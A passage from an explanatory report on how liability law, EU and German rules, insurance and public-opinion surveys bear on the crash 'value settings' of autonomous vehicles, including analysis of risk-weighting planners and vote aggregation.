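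A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles, but not most robotaxis. A House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May, as Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) report in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the manufacturer of a driverless truck would take on the duties of a human driver. The bill would not change strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, or existing common-law defences.

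If the manufacturer takes on a driver's duties, the older adult's family could challenge the value setting by asking whether a careful driver would have swerved, as well as whether a better design existed. The manufacturer would probably reply that a human driver in the same emergency might have done anything.

Other proposals would restrict lawsuits much more. An amendment that Brian Mast of Florida offered in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would reverse the saving clause, so that a manufacturer that met a federal standard would not be liable for failing to exceed it. Mazda would have won under that rule, because its lap belt met the standard and the Williamsons argued that it should have installed something better. The *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate on 6 August, has the same aim, and a bill with the same title was introduced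 in the House that day. The American Trucking Associations, a lobby group that supports the idea, says the BUILD America 250 Act already contains similar language.

These proposals might not protect a value setting, because there is no federal standard on crash weights for a lawsuit to exceed. This would be less clear if Congress also passed the *SELF DRIVE Act*, which would create a federal standard requiring a safety case. A manufacturer could then argue that a family demanding a different weight was asking for more than the standard required. The family could reply that a requirement to document a design does not set a standard for the design itself.

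Troy Nehls of Texas proposed a narrower limit that would bar punitive damages when a manufacturer had met certain standards (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (2026)). The transport secretary could add other standards if they rested on "a balancing of competing safety risks". A federal rule on crash weights would fit that description. Punitive damages made up $200 million of the verdict against Tesla in Florida, so the protection could be valuable to manufacturers even if families could still claim compensation.

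None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse. After Democrats won the House in November, advocates urged them to abandon the BUILD America 250 Act. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the committee responsible for it, said he wouldn't start from scratch (Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

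### The European compliance defence

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the product's defect. Suppose a law made carmakers fit a particular fire extinguisher, and one exploded. The carmaker could use this defence because it couldn't legally leave the extinguisher out.

Meeting a minimum standard doesn't block a lawsuit. If the law requires a car to stop within 70 metres, a carmaker may still fit brakes that stop it in 50. If it fits brakes that take 70 and the car hits someone who was 60 metres away, the victim can argue that the brakes were defective, and the carmaker can't claim that the law forced it to use them. Type approval shows that the car met the requirements, but it doesn't show that the requirements caused the defect.

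In the running example, a fully automated car with equal weights stays in its lane and kills the child. The parents sue, arguing that the car would have swerved if it had given the child a weight of 1.5. The manufacturer has a strong defence, because the EU ban on weighing personal characteristics forbids that weight. The manufacturer may not need this defence, since the directive protects only the safety a person is entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a car to break the law.

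But the ban rules out only one reason for swerving and doesn't require the car to stay in its lane. If the parents can show that swerving had a 0.25 chance of killing the older adult, and that the planner wrongly estimated 0.40, then even a car with equal weights should have swerved. The ban didn't cause that mistake, and it doesn't excuse a car that detected the child late or drove too fast past a row of parked vans.

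The EU's rule on occupants forbids favouring the passenger, but it doesn't require a car to give the passenger less weight than other people. Suppose a car gives its passenger half the weight it gives a pedestrian, and hits a barrier with a 0.40 chance of killing the passenger to avoid a 0.30 chance of killing a pedestrian. Equal weights were legal and would have kept the car in its lane. The manufacturer chose the lower weight, so it can't use the defence if the passenger dies.

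If the barrier had posed only a 0.20 risk, a car with equal weights would have hit it too. The passenger's family would then have to argue that the car should have given the passenger a weight above 1.5, which the rule forbids, so the defence should succeed.

Approval does not protect a manufacturer that broke the ban. If an authority approves a car because it overlooked a weight of 1.5 for children, the manufacturer still used that weight without any law requiring it. The breach could also lead a court to presume a defect, but the directive contains no presumption that a car is safe if it follows the rules.

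The defence also doesn't help with private cars that need a driver ready to take over, because the ban doesn't cover them. If such a car uses equal weights and kills the child, the manufacturer would have to defend that choice on its merits.

### Motor insurance pays first

In Germany, the child's parents could get compensation without mentioning the weight. The Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper, meaning the person or company that runs it on their own account, liable even without fault when the vehicle kills or injures someone. The keeper can normally escape liability to a pedestrian only if an extraordinary outside event caused the accident. The keeper must have insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. For an autonomous car, the total is limited to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, twice the usual limit.

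A victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment, but German law generally doesn't hold children under ten responsible for accidents with cars. Parents whose seven-year-old ran into the road and was killed would therefore get the full amount. That amount is small, usually little more than funeral costs and a payment for grief, which is often around €10,000 for each parent.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 has a similar effect. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, including a passenger or the car's owner. The act covers only vehicles that the government has officially recognised as able to drive themselves. The victim must show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that its software was defective. An insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was careless.

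In both countries, the insurer pays whether the car stays in its lane and hits the child or swerves and hits the older adult. Most families will be better off than under American law, because they don't need access to the planner or an expert who can measure its weights.

The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In Germany, the insurer takes over the right to claim from others who are liable for the harm. In Britain, anyone else who is liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer once the amount has been settled. The insurer has to prove what the family would have had to prove, so the same arguments about defects and compliance arise.

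If a German car killed a child because it used equal weights, the insurer would probably fail to recover its payout from the manufacturer, and everyone who pays motor insurance premiums would bear the cost. If the car had swerved because of an illegal weight of 1.5, the manufacturer would probably have to repay the insurer. Britain has no ban on weighing age, so a manufacturer there couldn't claim that the law required equal weights. It would have to argue that they were the safer design.

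Many of these claims will not be worth bringing. An insurer that has paid a family €30,000 has little reason to spend several times as much on simulations. It would have a much stronger reason if the child survived with a brain injury and needed decades of care. Courts may therefore examine value settings more often after serious injuries than after deaths.

An insurer has an advantage over a family because it sees many claims. If it covers a large fleet, it may notice that older pedestrians make up an unusual share of the people the cars hit. It could then sue, but it could also raise the premium or agree privately with the manufacturer on how to divide the costs. If the manufacturer runs the robotaxis and insures them through a company it owns, nobody will have a reason to recover the money.

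## Should law override learned moral preferences?

In the EU, a fully automated car that has learned to give a child a weight of 1.5 must use 1.0, no matter how many people prefer 1.5. In most of the US, no rule stops it from using the learned weight. Writers on such conflicts disagree about whether lawmakers, the public or existing law should have the last word, and some engineers have designed planners that could combine all three.

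### The duty to protect life

Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that lawmakers must decide. The argument starts from the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A state must not kill people, and it must take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers it knows about. It can allow road traffic, but it must make rules such as limits on drivers' blood alcohol.

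Because programmers decide in advance how a car will behave, the state has a new choice to regulate. Suppose a car with failed brakes must hit either five people or one. If the state requires the car to hit the one, the state is responsible for that death. If it forbids this, five people die. If it makes no rule, the manufacturer decides. Kirchmair thinks companies and private individuals have no right to make life-and-death decisions except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. Manufacturers also have little reason to address the problem, because neither choice helps sell cars.

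Making no rule has victims too, but that doesn't show that it breaches the state's duty to protect life. The European Court of Human Rights hasn't ruled on the question and often leaves states some discretion. A state that approved only cars much safer than human drivers could argue that it had taken reasonable precautions, since value settings affect few deaths.

The point about who has the right to decide is stronger. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) also argue in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle questions that ethics leaves unclear.

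A vaguely worded law can still leave the decision with companies. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the German act doesn't define "personal characteristics", so it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker worse than someone who obeys the law. They also find it plausible that the act opposes trading one life against several, while Kirchmair reads it as leaving that question open.

SAFER's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025) announces a paper in which Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Kirchmair analyse three traffic scenarios and find that German and EU rules use abstract language meant for human readers, while software needs numbers. If regulators don't translate the rules into numbers, manufacturers will. For example, an engineer can't tell from a duty to "minimise risks" whether a 1% chance of death is worse than a 20% chance of a broken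 leg.

### The human-rights objection to survey weights

In 2020 Mrinalini Kochupillai, Christoph Lütge and Franziska Poszler argued that some weights should be ruled out whatever the public wants. They accept that the Moral Machine collected useful data on people's intuitions, but argue that building its findings into machines would violate human rights law and human dignity. They cite tort cases, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the German ethics code. Lütge sat on the commission that wrote the code, and Poszler later helped design the Geisslinger planner.

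The basic argument for letting law override learned moral preferences is that everyone has the same right to life, so a majority can't vote to give one person less of it. This argument is very persuasive against weighting lives by sex or social status. If 70% of people preferred to save executives over homeless people, that would be no reason to give a homeless person less protection.

Age is a harder case than sex because people don't stay the same age. If every car favoured the young throughout a person's life, that person would get extra protection as a child and less in old age. Everyone could then be treated alike over a whole lifetime, which would never be true of a rule that favoured one sex. But people who were already old when the rule began would get less protection without having had the extra protection as children. The argument also depends on people accepting this exchange,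 and many survey respondents chose equal treatment when they could.

### Why public opinion might still count

"The Moral Machine Experiment" gives a practical reason to listen to the public. Even if ethicists agreed on how autonomous cars should behave, their work would be useless if citizens disliked the answer so much that they refused to use the cars.

In surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016, participants generally approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people. But when asked how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, participants gave a median answer of 59 out of 100 without a law requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one.

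A value setting that people dislike could cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose that in some country human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year, automated cars would kill 200, and the setting would save two more. If people disliked the setting enough to keep doing a tenth of all driving themselves, about 80 more people would die each year.

This argument depends on what people do, but the 2016 answers were about cars that nobody could yet buy. The argument also supports any setting that attracts customers, including one that favours passengers over pedestrians, which German and EU law forbid. Public resistance may be a good reason to introduce a rule slowly or explain it better, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

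Kirchmair gives surveys a larger role, using the public's strong preference for saving more lives to question the German doctrine that human dignity forbids offsetting lives against one another. But Kirchmair doesn't think surveys can settle the matter alone, because small changes to a dilemma can reverse people's answers. In one study cited by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, about 90% of people accepted diverting a runaway trolley from five people to one, but only about 10% accepted pushing a man off a bridge to stop it, although both choices would kill one person to save five. A survey that asks only how many people to save would miss whatever else changed their answers.

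Norbert Paulo and Kirchmair set out a way to combine public opinion with moral theory in a 2025 book, which Hölzer reviews. They adapt a method by Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane, under which a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and serious moral theories. The researchers first try to remove biases from the survey answers, for instance by offering an option to treat people equally. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

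Surveys and moral theories disagree about whether autonomous systems should favour the young. The Moral Machine's respondents favoured them, but 61.1% of participants in one of Bigman and Gray's studies preferred equal treatment. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while utilitarianism favours people with more years ahead of them. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore turn to human rights, which in their view prohibit age discrimination and so favour giving people of all ages equal weight.

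This tie-breaker doesn't always settle the question, because most laws against age discrimination don't protect a pedestrian from a carmaker, and many allow age distinctions that have a good enough reason. Hölzer adds that appealing to human rights may only repeat the Kantian argument, and that human rights can rule out a policy without determining which of the remaining ones to choose.

Hölzer also found what looks like a serious mistake in the book. Paulo and Kirchmair write that only 17.9% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment over saving more lives, and that 81.6% wanted to save more. According to Hölzer, the supplementary data show the reverse. But other evidence suggests that people want cars to count lives. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, most participants preferred a car that considered the number of lives and ignored personal features. Even so, public support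 for saving the larger group seems less certain than the book claims.

### Outvoted minorities

Even accurate surveys leave the problem of combining answers from people who disagree. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines the method that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed, which averages everyone's coefficients. Feffer and colleagues imagine a population split into a majority and a minority, each a group whose members all share the same views, and represent each group's preferences as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average is a third arrow between them, closer to the majority's.

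The minority wins a smaller share of the disputes than its share of the population. The table applies their formula to a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority therefore loses most heavily when the groups disagree most.

These figures assume honest answers. If people exaggerate to influence the result, the majority can always tilt its answers far enough to cancel the minority's. At 90°, it would have to tilt them by about 25°. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. People don't have to coordinate for this to happen, but they need to know roughly how large the groups are and where the average lies. Visitors to the Moral Machine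 had little reason to exaggerate, but they might have one if their answers controlled real cars.

Taking the median of each coefficient instead removes an individual's incentive to exaggerate, but in this two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Using the preferences of one person chosen at random would give the minority its fair share on average. But every car might then follow that person's views, which seems a poor way to make life-and-death decisions.

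*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) offers a more promising reply by showing that a single scoring rule of the same simple kind can give groups proportional influence over the long run, and nearly proportional influence fairly quickly over batches of decisions. In the 90° example, the combined arrow would have to be 27° from the majority's instead of 23°. But the proposal needs accurate models of individual preferences, and the paper doesn't establish how well it would work with noisier data, such as the few choices per voter in the Noothigattu system.

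*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) raises the same concern after studying how people think through kidney allocation. If the individual models are wrong, combining them can't represent the population. The paper suggests learning more from discussion, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. Feffer and colleagues also favour discussion alongside voting.

Proportional influence still wouldn't protect a minority from harm. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of voters and everyone else prefers to give their safety less weight. A proportional system would let the wheelchair users win 1% of the disputes, and cars would endanger them in the other 99%. Preventing that requires limiting what people can vote for.

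### Follow the law and drop the moral theory

The legal scholar Bryan Casey argued in a 2017 article, *Amoral Machines*, that engineers don't need to solve moral dilemmas, because companies will design cars around legal liability. He borrowed from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who suggested looking at law as a "bad man" would, caring only about its penalties. On this view, people who want better cars should make sure the penalties are right.

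This may be a good prediction of how companies behave, but it is a risky guide to design. A car designed only to avoid penalties would minimise expected payouts, so it would reproduce any flaws in the law of damages until lawmakers corrected them.

In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that would refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. Under their proposal, the law would place duties on the agents themselves, without necessarily giving them rights.

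In the earlier example with the retired victim and invented awards, swerving saves the manufacturer an expected $1 million. If a law banned age weights but the expected fine was $500,000, Casey's bad man would swerve and pay the fine, while a law-following car would stay in its lane.

In 2026, Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues described a wider field called legal alignment. It would make AI systems obey legal rules, use lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide the systems' reasoning, and borrow legal concepts to make them more trustworthy. One attraction is that laws come from institutions with some authority to settle disagreements, an authority that carmakers and survey teams lack.

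One difficulty is that the law often gives no answer. In a US state with no rule on weights, weights of 1.0 and 1.5 are both lawful until a court finds otherwise. Legal reasoning, such as comparison with earlier cases, can sometimes supply an answer. But American courts haven't decided whether to count lives or life-years in design-defect cases, so two careful lawyers could reach opposite conclusions.

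Some existing rules are much more specific. Hölzer describes UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically but need a driver ready to take over. Such a car may steer away from an imminent collision only under three conditions:

- Steering is at least as safe as braking, for its occupants and everyone else.
- It doesn't cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path.
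- It doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

The regulation mainly covers motorways, but the same conditions would decide the running example without using any weights. Swerving would put the older adult at more risk than the child, so the car would brake in its lane.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, wants braking to be the default for all automated cars, largely because a swerve is hard to control, as Davnall also argues. Braking also fits most of Paulo and Kirchmair's recommendations, such as reducing risk and ignoring personal characteristics. Braking by default is sensible while a car can't predict the results of a swerve. But if the car could reliably tell that swerving was safer, braking would no longer be the less risky option. Hölzer partly accepts this, recommending braking until engineers can manage the uncertainty.

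Law also differs from place to place, so the same car might weigh everyone equally in Munich and favour children in a country that doesn't ban this. Supporters of putting law first can reply that speed limits differ too, and that people usually have some say in the laws they live under. That is a reasonable answer for democracies, though foreign visitors can't vote there.

The hardest objection to letting law override learned moral preferences is that a law can be unjust. Suppose a government ordered cars to give an ethnic minority half the normal weight. A car that obeyed every law would comply. Its designers could make it obey only laws that respect basic human rights, but they would then need the moral theory they had hoped to avoid. But a carmaker free to ignore any law it considered unjust might use that freedom to ignore laws that hurt its sales. A narrow exception for serious violations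 of human rights would be safer than either extreme, although someone would still have to define it.

### Legal limits with learned preferences inside them

A planner can combine these approaches by treating the law as a set of limits and using learned preferences only where the law leaves a choice. Taking the two EU bans as the limits, the planner's task becomes:

minimise the total of (weight × probability of collision × severity of harm), subject to:

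1. weight of person A = weight of person B, if they differ only in personal characteristics
2. weight of a person outside the car ≥ weight of a person inside it

In the running example, the child and the older adult are both outside the car and differ only in age, so their weights must be equal and the learned weight of 1.5 has no effect. The car stays in its lane because staying has a harm score of 0.30 and swerving has a score of 0.40.

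Learned preferences can still influence how the car treats its passenger. Suppose staying in its lane has a 0.30 chance of killing a pedestrian and hitting a barrier has a 0.40 chance of killing the passenger. If the pedestrian has a weight of 1, the passenger's weight can be anything up to 1. The car stays in its lane if the passenger's weight is above 0.75 and hits the barrier if it is lower. The planner can use a passenger weight of 0.9 if people's answers imply it, but it has to reduce an implied weight of 2 to 1.

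The table applies German and EU limits to the nine attributes in the Moral Machine survey.

| Attribute | Room for learned preferences |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | None in Germany, where human life comes first |
| Age, sex, fitness, social status | Almost certainly none |
| More or fewer people | Open |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Probably open |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Only in favour of pedestrians |
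| Staying on course or swerving | Open |

Technology also limits which moral preferences a car can follow. Hölzer points out that current systems can't always detect how many people are in front of them, so a car may be unable to follow a preference for saving the larger group.

### A planner close to this design

Geisslinger and colleagues, whose planner appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, built something similar. Written as a formula, their risk cost is:

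risk cost = a × average risk + b × average difference between people's risks + c × worst possible harm − a × discount for responsibility

The weights a, b and c, which they left for society to set, apply to principles, not to people. Ignoring the responsibility discount and the car's own occupants, the running example looks like this:

| | Stay | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.15 | 0.20 |
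| Difference between the two people's risks | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Worst possible harm | 1 | 1 |

Staying is better on the first two measures and ties on the third, so the car stays whatever positive weights the public chooses.

The weights matter more when the principles disagree. In the earlier example, staying has a 0.30 chance of killing each of three people, and swerving has a 0.40 chance of killing a fourth. Swerving lowers the average risk across the four people from 0.225 to 0.10, but raises the average difference between their risks from 0.15 to 0.20. The car swerves unless b, the weight on differences in risk, is more than 2.5 times a, the weight on average risk. A survey could help choose that ratio without asking anyone to rank people by age or sex.

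The term for the worst possible harm needs particular care because it ignores probability. For example, one manoeuvre might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and another a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury half as severe. The second is 50 times as risky, but with equal weights and both risks below the planner's ceiling, the formula would choose it because its worst outcome is less severe. Survey participants would need to see such consequences before choosing a value for c.

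Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving the principles equal weights. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the 100 highest risks to the car were similar. But in the accidents that occurred, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, possibly because there were few accidents. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility discount.

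Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) commented on the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise one criticism of the planner, that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. The case with three people on one side shows such a conflict. But the planner has weights because principles conflict, so the conflicts aren't a fatal flaw if the people choosing the weights understand them.

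Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the planner estimates risk only from the car's own viewpoint. When a car overtakes in someone's blind spot, its next move may already be planned, but the other driver doesn't know what it will be. Their planner therefore also estimates how predictable the car is to others. In one simulation, the car merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't.

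The setting that averages the car's risk with other people's stays within both legal limits. Of the other two settings, minimising only the car's risk would break the rule against favouring occupants, and minimising only other people's risk is probably unlawful for the same reason as the fully altruistic knob.

### Choosing a risk ceiling

Most of the room for learned preferences is in ordinary driving. The public could help decide how much delay to accept for a cyclist's safety, or how much risk to allow. These questions are also easier to put to a vote than a full set of moral preferences.

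Suppose five people want ceilings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on some scale. The average is 4, but the last person could raise it to 6 by asking for 20. The median would stay at 3. If people want a result as close as possible to their own choice, they gain nothing by exaggerating when the median is used. A minority with uniform views could still be outvoted, but the law could set a maximum that no vote could exceed.

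The two legal limits may not be enough for every emergency. Paulo and Kirchmair imagine an empty self-driving car with failed brakes heading towards five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a small automated car with one passenger into its path. A planner that controlled both cars would do this to reduce deaths from five to one. It would comply with both limits, because it wouldn't use anyone's personal characteristics or put a passenger ahead of people outside. Yet Paulo and Kirchmair consider the manoeuvre wrong, much like pushing a man off a bridge. If lawmakers agree, they will have to add a limit on using an uninvolved person to stop a danger to others.
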